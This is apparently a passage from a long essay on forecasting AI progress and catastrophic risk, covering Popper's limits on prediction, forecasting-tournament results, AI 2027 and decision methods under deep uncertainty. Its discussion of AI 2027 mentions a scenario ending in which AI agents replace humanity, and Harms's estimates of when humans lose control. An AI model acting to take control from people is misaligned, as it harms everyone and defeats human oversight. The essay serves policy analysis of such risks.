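Karl Popper made a more radical argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth scientifically because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical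 physics. The physicist David Deutsch argues similarly in *The Beginning of Infinity* that probabilities make sense in Russian roulette, where we know everything that can happen, but not for future discoveries, which we can't list.

Masrani applies this to AI by distinguishing laws from trends. Halley's comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work then as it does now. Trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani accuses longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, of treating the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 as part of a law of progress towards superintelligence. In his letters to Mauricio, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he extends the argument from definite predictions to probabilities, though only for events that depend on future knowledge. He would accept a probability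 for a volcanic eruption but not for superintelligent AI.

That extension doesn't follow from Popper's argument. In 1982 Popper published a formal proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results" (quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*). The proof concerns the content of discoveries. A chess fan can be 99% sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move, and someone can likewise estimate the chance of a breakthrough without knowing what it will be.

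Masrani's other reason is that new knowledge can change a risk estimate completely, as when an inspector finds that a lift's cable is sound. But a forecast made on Monday of a 30% chance of rain on Wednesday was not meaningless just because people later learned whether it rained.

Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that forecasts of climate change also depend on technologies that nobody can predict in Popper's sense. Masrani answered that climate science rests on physical laws. Those laws determine how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide causes, but not how much people will emit.

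Popper's argument gives forecasters a reason to be less confident about dates. Andrew Wiles knew the state of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem better than anyone, yet he was close to giving up on it on the morning of 19 September 1994, when he saw how to repair it. Someone who doesn't know which discoveries a goal requires should therefore spread their probability over a wide range of dates, but they can still think some dates more likely than others.

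### How the forecasts turned out

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk of extinction and also answered questions that came due within a few years. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was published, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

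Superforecasters and experts also underestimated language models on three benchmarks, or standard tests. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. For the result on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. For the result on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, they were 20.1% and 43.5%.

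The Brier score measures how costly such a miss is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date, another gives it 50%, and a system passes in time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are

(1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 and (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25

One miss doesn't prove that a forecaster who said 5% is worse than one who said 50%. When an event doesn't happen, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. Over many questions, always saying 5% beats always saying 50% as long as fewer than 27.5% of the events happen. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84. Together with the three benchmarks, that looks like a pattern, but the four results are not independent tests because improvements in language models led to all of them.

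Kay and King could fairly say that anyone who relied on the 2.3% would have done better with "I don't know". But we can measure the forecasters' error only because they gave numbers. We can also see from the numbers that these forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

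Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat the algorithm. This counts somewhat against the forecasters, and also against Masrani's view that trends are a poor guide. The institute attributes the result partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen.

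A later group made more accurate forecasts about AI. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the results.

| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
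| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

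In every row but the last, the forecast was closer to the result than the starting figure was. The results depended on future knowledge, since somebody had to discover how to raise the scores, yet some of the forecasts were very accurate. They covered only a year, though, and an accurate median doesn't show that the individual forecasters were well calibrated. Some respondents even predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest that Epoch AI thinks possible.

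The respondents did less well on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. They put the chance of the rating rising at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. Epoch AI credits the respondents with getting the first two right. Their average Brier score over the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than they would have got by saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge their skill.

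The respondents' largest error in money terms was on revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, came closer with a forecast for OpenAI alone. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. It also finds that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed.

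Predictions without probabilities are much harder to grade. By July 2026, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. A 53% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 90% chance. The report's editors say that most of their predictions were long shots, but a list of hits and misses can't show how unlikely they were.

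### What counts as reaching it

In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Metaculus defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition but think it means little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. They write that they would support making a safe transition to human-level AI a global priority if they took the forecast at face value.

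Other forecasters use broader definitions. The AI Digest respondents forecast machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half expected them by 2030 and 90% by 2040. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Using Bostrom as the judge guarantees a clear answer, but the answer is about his opinion.

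Individual forecasters differ as widely. Epoch AI quoted Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, as giving a median date of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. All these estimates date from early 2026 or before. Because the definitions differ, the spread in dates is wider than the disagreement about any one event.

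Short-run accuracy hasn't yet shown whose timeline is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much we can infer from them about human work. The parts of a timeline that are easiest to check are therefore the least important. Kay made a similar complaint about Tetlock's questions, which he thought left out what decision-makers want to know.

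Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones but want more forecasts to be about AI's consequences. Researchers could measure how people do their jobs with and without AI, and forecasters could predict changes in employment or in military spending on AI. The revenue forecasts suggest that these outcomes will be harder to predict than benchmark results, but an official planning for unemployment would learn more from them.

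### Human judgement and machine forecasts

The book's publisher claims in its summary that the limits of certainty show "the power of human judgment over artificial intelligence". Frommelt (2023), in *Book Review: Radical Uncertainty*, also takes Kay and King to favour human judgement over AI. Kay and King distinguish puzzles, which have clear rules and one solution, from mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution, and they think people are good at mysteries. Kuper (2020), in *How to handle an uncertain future*, quotes their statement that "We are not defective versions of computers", but finds their view of people too kind, because people often respond to mysteries with conspiracy theories and scapegoats.

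Forecasting allows a direct comparison between people and AI systems, since neither can look up the answers. In 2023 language models often did no better than chance. They then improved quickly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, mostly behind AI systems. On Metaculus, AI systems came close to the combined forecast of the site's users but remained behind professional forecasters.

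People disagree about how long the best human forecasters will stay ahead of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to match them in 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. A commenter on the piece objects that ForecastBench compares a single model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. Using the median gives the superforecasters a substantial advantage, given how much it helped in the 2022 tournament.

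Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and has a commercial interest in the question, disputes the institute's account of when superforecasters expect AI to outperform them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it rejects "bullish" as a description of their views and argues for combining superforecasters with AI.

By early 2026, AI systems were better forecasters than most people, but not better than the best. Radical uncertainty doesn't explain the best people's remaining lead, because what nobody knows is hidden from both people and machines, and Popper's proof applies to both. Kay and King could reply that forecasting contests leave out mysteries. A reviewer of their book for the New Zealand site Pundit makes a similar point by imagining Obama asking a chatbot whether to attack bin Laden's compound. But Obama's human advisers gave him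 probabilities from 30% to 95%, and nobody has compared people with current AI systems on such decisions.

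## Deciding by narratives and robust strategies

Kay and King want people who face radical uncertainty to begin by asking "What is going on here?", a question Kay says sounds banal but isn't. They think Obama would have done better to start with it than with his advisers' percentages. The answer is the explanation that best fits the known facts, and it depends on the setting. For example, an offer to bet on the jack of spades means something different in a bar than in a boardroom.

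The next step is to form a reference narrative, a realistic story of how a person or organisation expects things to go, such as a business strategy or a personal financial plan. A risk is an event that could derail that story, which is why nobody speaks of the risk of winning the lottery. The BCG Henderson Institute's *Radical Uncertainty with John Kay* also tells decision-makers to challenge their narratives, then choose a plan that will survive if the narrative fails. That plan probably won't be the best possible one, but Kay argues that people may not know which plan was best even afterwards. He follows the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people "satisfice", or look for something good enough.

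Kay borrows modularity and redundancy from engineering. A modular system can lose one part without the rest failing, and a redundant system has more capacity than it seems to need. Before 2008, banks regarded both as inefficient and returned "surplus" capital to shareholders. A bank can rebuild that capital without knowing what will cause the next crisis.

King applies the same reasoning to pandemics, arguing that putting odds on one would have hindered preparation. He is right that a hospital doesn't need to know the probability of a new virus appearing in Wuhan in December 2019, but a health ministry has to decide how much to spend on preparing. Suppose a stockpile costs £100 million a year and would save £5 billion in a pandemic. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of a pandemic is above 2%, so officials who disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 10% can still agree to buy it.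 King himself calls pandemics "possible, even likely", and the case for preparing depends on some judgement of how likely they are.

### AI 2027 as a narrative

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of AI agents, each better at AI research than the last. In the darker of two endings, the agents replace humanity. The writers call the scenario their "best guess" and made it as concrete and quantitative as they could, though they knew it was only one of many possible futures.

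People can check the scenario because it is so concrete. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, something the scenario expects after 30 months would take about 46. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch found the story far-fetched when they studied it, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed close to reality.

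The disadvantage of detail is that it can lower a story's probability but never raise it, because A and B can't both happen more often than A alone. People easily miss this. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman called Linda, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thinks the scenario persuades people in a similar way. He supposes that it needs eight unlikely developments, each independent of the others and each with a 5% chance:

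0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

Marcus concludes that the chance of the darker ending within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. But the steps aren't independent, because in the story each AI system helps to build the next. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight happening is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Other stories could also lead to the same ending, and its probability is the total for all of them. Marcus's stronger objection is that the writers don't say how likely their scenario is compared with others.

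Even the most likely story can be a poor basis for a plan. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the AI 2027 scenario unrealistically smooth because it leaves out surprises such as wars, scandals and strange new laws. Any particular surprise is unlikely, but some will happen, and Harms thinks surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up. He thinks humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. A government that used the most likely story as its reference narrative would therefore plan for a date that Harms thinks is probably too early.

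Narayanan and Kapoor offer a rival narrative in which AI is a "normal technology" that spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did. Kay and King would have the supporters of each narrative challenge the other. That is sensible, but months of argument changed few minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament. An official with a limited budget still has to decide how seriously to take each narrative, and a rough probability is one way to express that judgment.

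### Robust decision making

Another option is to look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever story comes true. Around 2000, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or probabilities. Analysts using the method compare hundreds or thousands of stories by computer, rather than the two or three used in traditional scenario planning.

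The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain the method in *Tough enough?* through a study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who examined when governments should supplement a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

1. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy in which people with different preferences decide what energy to use, and their decisions affect what others do later.
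2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. A search algorithm then found 1,611 combinations of values to represent all the possible ones.
4. They varied the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future.
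5. They looked for policies with low regret across the futures. Combining the tax and the subsidy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if the technology either became more efficient at scale or taught its users something.
6. The last step is to search the full range of combinations for futures in which the advice fails. Analysts can use these failures to design better policies and then repeat the process.

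Some members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have used such methods to argue against expected-value reasoning about the long-term future. They accept expected-value calculations for comparing health charities backed by good evidence. But they think that when uncertainty is high, such calculations give a false impression of precision and lead people to neglect dangers nobody has thought of. They point to risk managers in finance, who assume that every risk on their list could happen and ask how much damage it would do before and after precautions. Other effective altruists reply that longtermists use these calculations only as an aid. Assuming that every listed risk could happen still requires judgements of likelihood, because someone has to decide which risks to list.

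Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness is a real alternative to maximising expected value. A robust policy does well in most plausible futures, but "most" requires a way of counting them. Counting 1,611 futures equally amounts to giving each a probability of 1/1,611. Choosing the policy that is acceptable in the most futures is then the same as maximising expected value when acceptable outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0.

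Analysts can also test a policy against many probability distributions instead of many futures. But if one distribution is correct and you assign each a probability of being correct, their weighted average again gives a single probability for each future. Mogensen and Thorstad think this might be avoidable, because the evidence may be too poor to make any distribution correct, in which case the weights aren't probabilities. They aren't sure this will convince people, partly because RAND's analysts often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist.

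They also criticise using regret, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. For catastrophes they prefer a fixed threshold, since an outcome that kills everyone is catastrophic even if nobody could have avoided it. They reach no firm verdict on the method and note that it is too new to have a track record on long-term decisions.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can choose among three AI policies, and AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous. All the values below are invented.

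| | Benign future | Dangerous future |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | −100 |
| Reversible limits | 8 | −20 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of the dangerous future, the expected values are

No limits: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Reversible limits: 8(1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 28p

Halt: 0

Reversible limits beat no limits when p is above 2/82, or about 2.4%, and beat a halt when p is below 8/28, or about 28.6%. People who put p at 5% and people who put it at 25% should therefore choose the same policy. They need to agree only that p is between those two thresholds.

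Now suppose the government refuses to use probabilities and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the benign future, the regrets are 0 for no limits, 2 for reversible limits and 10 for a halt. In the dangerous future, they are 100, 20 and 0. The largest regrets are 100, 20 and 10, so the government should choose the halt. It would also choose the halt if it compared only the worst outcomes. It would choose no limits if it compared only the best outcomes, but it would then be ignoring the danger. Refusing to use probabilities therefore doesn't by itself favour a permissive policy.

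The example also shows why Mogensen and Thorstad distrust regret. Suppose the government could also subsidise a race to build AI, worth 25 in the benign future and −200 in the dangerous one. Adding this fourth policy raises the halt's regret in the benign future to 25, while the largest regret for reversible limits stays at 20. Under the regret rule, the government should then switch from a halt to reversible limits, even though the rule ranks the added policy last. A fixed threshold for acceptable losses avoids this problem, but someone has to set it. If the threshold is 30, both reversible limits and a halt are acceptable, but if it is 10, the government has to choose the halt.

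### The case for carrying on

In 2023, Tyler Cowen concluded from radical uncertainty that we should "take the plunge" with AI. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI either. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other imagined future. He also thinks that because destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

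Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying nobody knows what will happen, so everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. We also couldn't put the chance that the aliens want to kill us at 1% just because killing us was one of 100 possible aims we had listed. As with Keynes's countries, the figure would depend on how we drew up the list.

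Past cases don't settle how large the risk from AI is. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture. None of them killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own estimate at the time was 33%.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. Cowen's warning about long arguments is fair, because a chain of uncertain steps can look stronger than it is. But his optimism also depends on a forecast that AI will turn out as well as fire and printing did.

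Chivers's complaint about vague words applies to Cowen's "distant possibility," which could mean 1% or 10%. In the invented example, having no limits would be the best policy if the probability were 1%, but much worse than reversible limits if it were 10%.

### Policies that help in either future

Narayanan and Kapoor asked for policies that help even if the risk is negligible in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They develop this advice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue for resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They recommend early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. These measures should help whether the risk is low or high, so they also satisfy the reader who objected that policies should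 help if the risk is high.

Some of their other proposals don't satisfy that reader. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open releases of AI models, more competition between developers, and a variety of regulators. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because a government can't recall one after people have downloaded it.

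Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible also rules out most insurance, since home insurance is a waste of money if the house never burns down. Reversible limits fail this test in the invented example because they lose 2 in the benign future, yet they are the best policy if the chance of danger is 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument against limits is that limits may do harm even in the dangerous future. If only a few companies control powerful AI, many applications will depend on the same models, and one flaw could affect them all. This resembles Kay's argument for modularity. If limits made the dangerous future worth −110 instead of −20, they would be worse than no limits in both futures, whatever the probability of danger. Researchers can investigate whether limits have this effect without agreeing on p(doom).

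### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn calls the first quantity "belief" and 1 minus the second "plausibility".

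He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you assume the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen. It resembles the range in an imprecise probability, though Lohn warns that when experts conflict, belief and plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability.

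Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is C plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Two groups whose p(doom) estimates differ by a factor of 250 could even have the same C and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe.

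The probability formula is unreliable when there is little evidence. If you had seen only one face of the die and it had a star, C would be 1/6 and N would be 0, which gives a probability of 100%.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another is 20% and 80% certain. One standard rule gives catastrophe a belief and a plausibility of 4.2% each. Another treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges such problems and concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. But the extra questions could show whether an expert's low estimate comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger.

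### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives similar advice about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Even people known for short timelines give a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker summing this up as "you have no idea when it will happen", which he thinks is a much better summary than "4 years".

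Forecasts of a single date also keep changing. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then brought them forward in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

Ord warns ministers not to choose whichever credible date for transformative AI they like best, just as a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for certainty, which may come only when AI is already transforming the world. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may need the opposite advice, because he thinks they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He also advises them to avoid plans that depend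 on today's politicians and companies, because different ones may be in charge by 2035.

This comes close to Kay and King's advice to choose plans that survive surprises, but Ord uses probabilities to compare the plans. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. If a book needs five years to have any influence, and would be useless once transformative AI arrives, it keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord's median date is about 12 years away, so a project that takes that long would keep about half. It could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as the alternatives. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now than later because fewer people are doing it now, which favours some of the shorter projects.
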